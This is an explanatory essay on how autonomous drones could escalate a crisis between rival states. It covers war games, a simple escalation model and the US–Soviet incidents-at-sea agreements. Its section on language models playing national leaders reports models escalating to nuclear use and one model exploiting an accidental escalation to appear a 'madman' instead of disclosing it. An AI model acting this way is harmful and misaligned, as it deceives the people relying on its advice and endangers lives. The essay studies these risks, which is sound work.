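# Deconfliction, crisis channels and reversible responses as limits on escalation between autonomous military systems

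## How autonomous systems can escalate a crisis that nobody wants

Armed forces are buying large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. People steer most of them by radio, but some are autonomous, meaning that once switched on they select some of their own actions without a human approving each one. When rival states send autonomous systems into the same disputed sea or airspace, the machines can turn a small incident into a crisis before any commander has decided anything. Three methods may help prevent this. Deconfliction keeps forces from colliding with, firing on or misreading one another, without requiring them to cooperate in anything else. A crisis channel is a communication line that rivals set up in advance so they can reach each other quickly during an incident. A reversible response is an action whose effects somebody can end or repair, so that the earlier situation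 largely returns.

The United States is moving fast towards wider use of autonomous military systems. A new four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes is to start operating by October 1, 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in the choice of targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

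Suppose that states A and B claim the same strip of sea, and each patrols it with an autonomous drone. One night a faulty sensor takes B's drone 400 metres across the line that A regards as its border. A's drone turns towards it and jams its radio, cutting its link to base. B's programmers wrote a rule that treats a lost link combined with an approaching aircraft as the start of an attack, so B's drone fires a warning burst. A's drone fires back and shoots it down. Ninety seconds have passed, and the duty officers in both countries are still reading the first alert. Apart from the sensor, everything worked as its designers intended. Neither government wanted a fight, but B has lost an aircraft, and its ministers must now decide what A intended.

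### What counts as escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. The sides often disagree about what is significant. In 1995, NATO planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence site in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the task. Serbian leaders considered this a major escalation because NATO had not previously used the weapon in that war.

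*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) extends an older distinction between two kinds of unwanted escalation to autonomous weapons. Accidental escalation follows from an unplanned event, such as a malfunction or a collision. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that affects the other side in a way the actor did not foresee. German bombers set off accidental escalation in August 1940 when they lost their way and hit London. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and the Blitz followed. The Tomahawks over Bosnia were an example of inadvertent escalation. The encounter over the disputed sea involves both kinds, because B's drone crosses the line by accident and A's drone jams it on purpose, under a rule written without foreseeing how B's software would treat a dead link.

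Threats of punishment can deter a deliberate attack, but they do nothing to prevent a sensor failure and little to stop a programmer from unknowingly writing a rule that will alarm the other side. Better engineering and more distance between patrols guard against sensor failures. Programmers can avoid writing alarming rules only if they know what the rival fears.

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the legal distinction between them is also unclear. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This definition is too narrow for studying escalation, because a machine that only chooses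 its own course or decides when to jam can cause an incident without selecting a target. The directive also covers autonomous functions on armed vehicles that people steer.

Most drones in use today depend on a link to an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded an aerial, ground or sea drone that handles a whole mission alone, though automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine. They say Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but they also call it "fully autonomous", which shows how loosely even specialists use the term.

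### Four causes

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, set out the main reasons for concern in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Four of these reasons apply directly to an encounter like the one above.

Machines can react faster than people can review what they do. A drone only has to match its sensor readings to a stored rule, while a duty officer has to notice the alert, work out what happened and perhaps find a superior with the authority to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre fear that combat could become too fast for this process, so that mishaps commanders now contain, such as a shot at the wrong target, would escalate before anyone could step in. Chinese scholars have written of this prospect as a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans as "hyperwar". Competition pushes both sides towards faster combat even if neither likes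 it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked how his country would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Machine speed led to inadvertent escalation in a war game that RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes. For most drones in 2026, this danger is still in the future. In Ukraine, three to six people run a typical strike by a single small drone, and a commander decides whether to engage.

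Autonomous systems can also escalate a crisis because they handle unfamiliar situations poorly. A government can tell a ship's captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and a good captain will know how to apply that order when something unexpected happens. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a machine would follow its programming even where the rules no longer made sense. It can do harm without malfunctioning, simply by doing something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position. Since no commander can foresee every situation, sending such a system into a crisis commits its owner to certain actions in advance.

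Part of this argument is out of date. The 2021 paper held that the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance, and cited a critique of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Models of late 2026 follow broad instructions in ordinary language, and can explain what "don't start a war" would rule out over a disputed sea. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, deny that this amounts to judgement. They argue that language models predict likely sequences of symbols and only appear to deliberate, and that leaders who forget this will defer to them too readily. The warning about deference is fair. But B's ministers will care about what A's drone did, whether or not it deliberated, so the risk of escalation depends on how reliably a system behaves in unusual situations.

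On that question, a narrower version of the 2021 argument still holds. The AI routinely used aboard drones does limited jobs, such as recognising the outline of a ship, and does not take political guidance into account. A more capable model could, but its owners would have little evidence for trusting it in a crisis, when it matters most, because real crises are rare and unlike one another, and the rival may be trying to deceive it. The point about commitment in advance applies to any machine that runs on fixed rules, however sophisticated the rest of its software.

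Trouble can also come from two sets of rules that nobody has tested together. A's fairly mild rule is to jam an intruder, and B's prudent rule is to treat jamming by an approaching aircraft as an attack. Engineers who examined either drone alone might find nothing wrong with it, because the shot results from how the two rules interact. Since each side keeps its rules secret, the first full test of the combination is a real incident. Horowitz and Scharre point to financial markets, where interacting trading programs played a part in the crash of May 2010, and Erskine and Miller think the same could happen between autonomous aircraft or undersea vehicles. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a speculative scenario in which leaders who want to look tough in a negotiation tighten their defence policies and write them straight into the drones. One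 boundary violation then sets off a response that crosses a deeper boundary, and so on.

If an autonomous system opens fire, the rival government also has to decide whether national leaders meant it as a message or the system malfunctioned. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human forces create the same problem, because soldiers sometimes exceed their orders. Autonomy adds the possibility that no person chose to fire. Outsiders cannot tell by looking at the machine whether a person made the decision. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, some weapons can already work fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The same aircraft may therefore have a human behind its decisions one day and none the next. A government can blame the software for a provocation it ordered, and may not be believed when it truthfully denies ordering one. It also cannot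 always prove good faith by recalling the machine, which may be out of radio contact.

The downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 suggests how long such doubt can last. The American cruiser Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis combat system, shot down the airliner after its crew mistook it for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate and have continued to cite it for decades, according to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The paper attributes the misidentification to Aegis, whereas the US Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked and the crew had misread its data. Whichever account is right, the American explanation did not persuade Iran's leaders, even though an identifiable captain had given the order to fire.

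Autonomy does not always increase doubt. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous ships that fire on anything inside a set distance. If the ships do this reliably and the approaching side knows it, everyone understands where the line is. Sacks regards this as the most stable of his cases. The blockade becomes dangerous when the ships are unpredictable or the warning has not reached the other side. Stability then depends largely on whether a state will tell its rival how its machines behave, which armed forces are usually reluctant to do.

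### A simple model of the exchange

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how these causes combine. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let x be the size of the first act, such as B's drone crossing the line. Side A answers with an act of size ax, where a describes how strongly A responds. Side B multiplies that by b, which gives abx. Each further exchange multiplies the result by ab again, so after n exchanges the size is

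x(ab)^n

Suppose two autonomous systems respond to each other, one with a times the force it just faced and the other with b times. The exchange dies out only if ab is below 1. Otherwise, it continues until humans step in. If they take T seconds to do so and each round takes t seconds, the number of rounds, n, is about T/t.

Suppose people need five minutes to intervene (T = 300) and an exchange takes one minute (t = 60), so five exchanges take place before they can act. If each side answers with 20 per cent more than it received, a = b = 1.2 and ab = 1.44, so the original act grows to about 6.2 times its size after five exchanges. If each side answers with 10 per cent less, a = b = 0.9 and ab = 0.81, so the act shrinks to about 0.35 times its original size.

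Speed is harmful only when combined with strong replies. If t is cut to ten seconds, the same five minutes hold thirty exchanges. In the growing case, the act reaches about 56,000 times its first size, which in practice means only that both sides would have run out of weapons long before. In the shrinking case, it falls to about 0.002 times its first size. Faster machines amplify whatever tendency the two sets of rules already have, and a machine that reliably answers with less than it received could be safer than a frightened crew.

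In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a book into the millions by reacting to each other. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how two booksellers let software price their copies of an out-of-print biology text. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and some hours later the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.268. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which takes the more expensive copy from roughly $2.2 million, on the day a colleague of Eisen's found it, to the peak of $23,698,655.93. After somebody noticed, one seller's price dropped to $106.23. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, and one of them even cut the price slightly every time. The comparison with weapons is limited, since neither seller was afraid of the other and a delay of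 days did them no harm.

Military replies can escalate in a similar way when people are in charge. In February 2018, according to The Forge, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel went on to strike air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the situation. The episode suggests that replies can exceed what provoked them even when people have time to think, but it isn't evidence about machine speed, because commanders chose each step.

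The three methods of prevention affect different parts of the formula. Deconfliction makes initial incidents less frequent. If two patrols come into conflict once a year instead of once a month, the danger over the year falls by a factor of twelve, although each incident is as bad as before.

A crisis channel brings correction sooner, which lowers T. If officers reach each other after two minutes instead of five, there is time for two exchanges instead of five, and the growing case stops at about 2.1 times the original act. If exchanges take ten seconds, however, twelve fit into those two minutes and the act grows about eightyfold, so people on even a good telephone line cannot keep up with the machines.

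Reversible responses, such as having a drone follow an intruder instead of shooting at it, lower a and b. If B always answers with 1.2 times what it received, A can make the exchange die out on its own by keeping a below about 0.83. This assumes that B keeps responding the same way, but B may well take mild replies for weakness and push harder.

The model also measures every act on a single scale, whereas a real exchange may escalate in jumps, from jamming to gunfire or from a lost machine to a dead pilot. It omits uncertainty about intent, although B's reply to a shot depends on whether B thinks A ordered it, so b can change during the exchange. It also omits allies and nearby units that may join in. Finally, it assumes that the exchange stops when people take over, though they may be angry, badly informed or under pressure from their own public.

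There is some historical support for that last assumption. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that provocative incidents can worsen a crisis but that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is a good reason to doubt that a collision between drones would lead straight to war. In those past cases, however, people decided when to fire. Autonomy could remove that check from the early stages of a crisis, which may then have escalated before leaders can respond. Their response will depend partly on how much they mind losing an uncrewed machine, and war games and real shootdowns offer some evidence about this.

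## What war games and drone shootdowns show about escalation

In the hypothetical encounter over the disputed sea, B lost a drone and nobody died. Experiments with American military personnel suggest that B's planners would respond more mildly than if a crew had been aboard. Those experiments concern remotely piloted drones, and people made every decision to retaliate. There is less evidence on partly autonomous forces, and it comes from a 2020 RAND war game and from simulations in which language models act as national leaders. In several of those simulations, the models escalated.

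### Lost drones and lost crews

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested how much the response to a shootdown depends on whether the aircraft had a crew. Its 28 players, all with military experience, worked in seven teams of three to five as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was the same. Each team had thirty minutes to draw up a response.

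None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams still wanted to respond. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, promised force if it happened again and gave future drones a fighter escort. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. In the games where a crew died, an army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies. Even these teams chose targets to limit Katunian deaths.

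Seven games is a very small sample, but the results split perfectly between the crewed and drone versions. If three of the seven teams would have launched a strike regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that all three landed in the crewed version would be 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

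In their discussions, drone teams joked about their loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. Anger played some part in the other games, but every team talked mostly about preventing the next attack. The drone teams worried about looking weak too, but they judged that a Predator, worth a little over $4 million, did not justify airstrikes that might kill Katunians and start a larger fight. Such restraint depends on how much the owner values the machine. Lin-Greenberg expects it to weaken after repeated losses, and sooner in a state with few drones.

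All the players in the games were American, and none was an elected politician. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with Katunia's reaction to its response. Katunian forces had clearly fired the missile, so no team had to ask whether a person or a program had made the decision. The mild reaction to losing an uncrewed aircraft probably carries over to autonomous drones, because they have nobody aboard either. But the games don't show how planners would react if they suspected a software fault, or if the rival's autonomous drone had killed one of their own sailors.

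On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already bad because the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran. The United States responded with a cyber attack. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), the incident stayed contained because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump gave the same reason, saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference.

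The United States came close to retaliating, however. In a tweet the next day, Trump wrote that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The lack of a crew mattered to his decision, but so did a late question about casualties. A different president, or Trump with a lower casualty estimate, might have gone ahead.

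Two shootdowns in 2015 also suggest that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases resemble Lin-Greenberg's experiment but lack its controls, since Russia had already let one shootdown pass before the second. A drone is also easier to disown because it has no crew to be captured or killed. But losing a crew does not automatically lead to war. When North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States mobilised on a large scale but did not attack.

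If everyone expects a mild response, shooting at drones becomes more tempting. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in a separate war game. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reported a talk in which Lin-Greenberg contrasted an "escalation control effect" with a "moral hazard effect". Moral hazard, a term from economics, means taking more risks when one bears less of the consequences. It may apply to the drone's owner as well as to the side that shoots. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more attractive by improving the chances of success, lowering its economic cost or raising its political rewards. None of these effects is certain, and the dissertation found that robotic technology made no significant difference to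 Russian public support for an intervention.

Whether drones make a disputed border safer therefore depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. In an invented example, crewed patrols produce two incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, for an average of 0.2 escalations a year. If drones cut the chance to 4 per cent but bring six incidents a year, the average rises slightly, to 0.24. Shootdowns provide evidence mainly about the chance that an incident escalates, and much less about how many incidents there will be.

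### Machine speed in RAND's war game

People had time to think in all of these cases. In RAND's 2020 war game, machine speed led to inadvertent escalation. The players also switched their systems between autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment, much as a government might put forces on alert.

Letting machines fire without asking can make a threat more believable, because the commander has partly given up the chance to change course. But, as with the autonomous blockade, the rival has to know about the change, and a rival that interprets the change as preparation to attack may shoot first. The change also removes a human check at a tense moment.

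RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, because an attacker who kills a crew can expect a harsher response than one who destroys a machine. A government that replaces crewed patrols with drones may face calmer disputes after an attack but a greater risk of being attacked. However, RAND's players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with drones as a sign of weaker commitment.

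RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. Today's language models have made part of that judgement outdated, but it still applies to a drone whose software cannot process a diplomatic message. The evidence on speed comes from one exploratory game, which is its main weakness. The game makes fast, unintended escalation plausible but does not show how often it would happen, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

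### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, which date from 2023 or earlier, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). However, none of the models reduced tensions over the course of a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). These findings are compatible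 because Rivera and colleagues scored actions by severity, so one invasion can outweigh many trade talks.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed with the scenario. Most of the newer simulations lack this valuable comparison with people.

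The most detailed of these war games is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it covers every choice from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of those higher options are threats. King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes.

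Payne also built accidents into the games. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would push it one to three steps higher, and only that side would know. At least one such accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this rule. The rule makes the headline results harder to interpret, but it also reproduces the doubt about intent that a malfunctioning drone creates. The models could admit an accident in their public statements, but some exploited it instead. Gemini, for example, chose to "leverage this 'madman' perception" to keep territory.

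Two larger experiments asked for single decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which their side has nuclear weapons and the opponent has none. Launching always wins, and the models are told that the leadership expects a win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crises, and posed each question five times. On a much smaller scale, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, a few times each.

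The four simulations from 2026 offered very different ways of backing down:

| Simulation | De-escalating moves on offer | How often the models chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender; also a return to pre-crisis positions | Concessions: never. Return to pre-crisis positions: 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of choices |
| Touchent | Levels 0 to 5 on a ten-point scale: passing, diplomacy and economic pressure | The main results count launches. Two quoted examples of restraint still chose level 8, the highest conventional level |
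| Jensen and colleagues | "No escalation", one of five options | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most, in 58 per cent of answers |
| League and Dawson | No menu; players made up their own moves | Players found ways out in two versions, but not once Red had an explicit goal |

The models in Payne's games sometimes moved to less violent actions but never made concessions, which his rules help explain. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose ground. A lead of five points won the game, and no victory condition rewarded saving lives. One briefing also told the models that backing down would drive allies away, and another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

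GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and how far it escalated varied greatly with the game. In Payne's games, it reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. It launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's trials, depending on the scenario and language. Every model Jensen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

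Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can override. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training data, in which the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson think the game itself may be responsible. Their players avoided war even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only when Red was also told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

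The goal probably matters a great deal, but it cannot explain everything, because models given the same instructions behaved differently. In Touchent's version where their side was certain to win without launching, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. Unlike Payne's game, League and Dawson's had no menu and, at first, no set goals, and they acknowledge that a few runs cannot show which difference mattered.

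Details with no strategic meaning could also change the outcome. In the version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

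### Why the findings do not conflict

People responded calmly to lost drones and models were often aggressive in nuclear crises, but no one gave both the same scenario. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost one aircraft and had to decide how much the loss mattered. Payne's models were fighting over alliances, territory or a government's survival, and Touchent's had been ordered to win. None of the four simulations from 2026 tested whether a model would react differently to losing a machine than to losing a crew. A fair comparison would give models the Katunia scenario, with the same half hour's worth of background and the same freedom to propose any response that the human players had.

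Both tendencies could appear in the same crisis. B's ministers might be inclined not to respond to the loss of a drone, and then receive a list of options from a model that tends to favour threats. Nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use models to advise human strategists. The simulations are relevant evidence about such advisers. Unstable answers may be as worrying as aggressive ones, because an official who asks once cannot know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice.

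These war games are much weaker evidence about the software that steers a patrol boat. A model playing a president is given a long account of allies, reputations and stakes, then chooses a policy for a whole country. The boat's software processes radar tracks and camera images many times a second and chooses a heading, a speed or perhaps a warning signal. It cannot mobilise an army or threaten a city. Panda and Reddie's explanation does not apply to it, because it typically combines written rules with image recognition, neither of which draws on books about nuclear strategy. When it causes an incident, the likely reason is a misread sensor or a rule that did not fit the situation.

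The gap would narrow if a navy let a language model plan the boat's patrol or decide how to respond to a challenge. The model would still have different instructions and far fewer possible actions than the leaders in Payne's war game, so the navy would have to test that combination of model, instructions and actions. Payne's scoring is still a relevant warning, because an engineer who rewards a boat for holding its position and gives it no credit for turning away makes backing down a losing move. To find out whether a boat is likely to escalate, the navy would need to run its actual software against the manoeuvres a rival might make, which is much easier if the two sides have already agreed how their vessels should behave when they meet.

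## Rules for encounters between rival forces

Rivals can agree on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other even when they agree on almost nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972, and other navies later copied much of their agreement. These agreements probably made encounters between crews safer, though it is hard to say by how much. They cover uncrewed ships and aircraft poorly because the negotiators assumed there would be people aboard.

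### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces routinely harassed each other at sea. Aircraft flew low over ships, ships bumped one another on purpose, and crews staged mock attacks. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had already made several close passes by the American carrier Essex tried another and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs negotiated a text in only two nine-day sessions, a speed that Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits to practical discussion away from political attention. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

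Most of the agreement restricts what captains and pilots may do near the other side. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarises its terms. Ships must avoid collisions and keep out of the way of the other navy's formations. A ship may follow and watch another, but only from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering" it. Nobody may simulate an attack, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Aircraft commanders must approach with great caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

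The rules required little trust, so governments that distrusted each other could accept them. The agreement did not require either side to change its ships, weapons or war plans. A captain could see for himself whether a gun was pointing at his ship, so neither side needed inspectors. Both navies also risked losing ships and crews if the harassment went on. Pedrozo adds that the agreement raised the standing of the Soviet Navy in a country that thought of itself as a land power, and that both governments wanted free use of the oceans.

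Two careful captains can still collide if neither knows which way the other will turn. In 1974 the navies therefore adopted a table of short codes, each with one fixed meaning, which ships can send by flag, flashing light, Morse or voice. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, lists more than fifty of them, including these:

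| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Tell me your course, your speed and how you intend to pass |
| RT9, then 6 | I shall cross behind you at a distance of 600 metres |
| RU2, then 5 | I shall begin a turn to port in about five minutes |
| PJ3 | Caution, my steering has failed |
| UY10 | I am testing my guns |
| ZL3 | I received your signal but did not understand it |

Ships address each other on a shared radio channel as "U.S. WARSHIP" and "RUSSIAN WARSHIP", so neither has to know the other's name. Aircraft crews communicate by voice because they can't easily read signal flags.

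Much of this would suit a machine, because a fixed code leaves software less to interpret than an open conversation in a foreign language. An autonomous boat could announce that it will cross 600 metres behind a warship, and the warship's crew could measure whether it did. But the table has no code for a vessel with nobody aboard, or for one that has lost contact with its operators. Software programmed with only one agreement's signals could also misread another's. Twelve NATO members have agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, and the American instruction warns that their signals may differ.

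### Yearly reviews and the incident record

After an incident, an American commander reports it promptly and sends a detailed account within 15 working days. The account should include a chronology, a chart of both sides' movements and, if possible, narrated video, which the Navy considers by far the most convincing evidence. Officers in Washington can discuss the case with the Russian naval attaché soon after it happens. Under the instruction, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, which go through separate channels. Disputed cases go to a yearly meeting between the two navies.

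*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a run of incidents in 1980 strained this arrangement. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan. In April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with such complaints, and that the Soviets might respond to a postponement by calling the agreement broken and insisting on renegotiating it. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish outings, and the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

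The reviews also changed how both sides behaved, according to John Lehman, the US Navy secretary. He said in 1983 that when the Americans complained of a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets disliked how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. The owner of autonomous vessels could make a similar correction on every vessel running the same software by rewriting a rule, whereas a crew has to learn the new procedure and remember it under pressure.

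In the best-known figures, reported by Pedrozo, incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War. No serious incident occurred between them, which Pedrozo credits partly to the agreement.

That part is hard to measure, because relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, which might have calmed their navies anyway. Incident counts also depend on what crews report. In its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), the U.S. Navy told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the yearly talks. The Navy sent that message on March 8, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was still preparing for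 the next review while most other contact was breaking down.

On February 12, 1988, two Soviet frigates rammed the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships had entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, claiming the right of innocent passage, under which a ship may cross another state's coastal waters if it does nothing threatening. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, so it did not cover the ramming, although Pedrozo lists it among the agreement's problems. The Soviet captains meant to push the Americans out, so the ramming was not a misunderstanding. The two governments settled the legal dispute in 1989 with a joint statement confirming the right of innocent passage.

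The same difficulty would arise in the strip of sea that states A and B both claim. A considers the strip its own territory, so A could deny that rules for international waters apply there.

Another American-Soviet agreement from 1989 comes closer to fitting that encounter. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) contains its text. It extends to land and territorial waters, protects equipment as well as people, and defines aircraft without mentioning a crew. Forces that accidentally cross a border must keep trying to contact the other side, which must tell them what to do. They then leave or go to a place the other side has chosen. The agreement also restricts interference with command networks where it could cause harm. A side that receives a report of such interference and finds itself responsible must quickly stop.

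These clauses cover both B's stray drone and A's jamming, but B does not accept A's line, so it could not follow the procedure for straying into foreign territory without seeming to concede the border. Every step also relies on a person to notice the problem, call the other side and get an answer, and the encounter between the drones lasted less than ninety seconds. The procedure would help only if engineers built its first steps into the machines, so that A's drone issued a challenge before jamming and B's drone turned back when challenged.

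### The Pacific agreements and ships without crews

China and the United States were slower to write such rules. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the EP-3's crew for eleven days after its emergency landing. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships acting under government direction stopped in front of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and forced it to brake hard. A 1998 agreement, which FAS reproduces, had already provided for yearly meetings where the two militaries could discuss such events, but it did not give captains a list of forbidden manoeuvres.

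Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who had worked on the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China, argued in 2012 against adding an agreement on how their navies should manoeuvre near each other. The two countries disagree about what foreign military ships may do in a country's exclusive economic zone, so rules on manoeuvring would leave the cause of the incidents in place. Most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 also came from civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind. He also thought a deal would flatter a Chinese navy that then had no aircraft carrier. China now has three carriers, so that objection is out of date. His other objections still hold, and the problem of civilian agencies could get worse with drones, because a government can easily hand an uncrewed boat to its coast guard or to a company.

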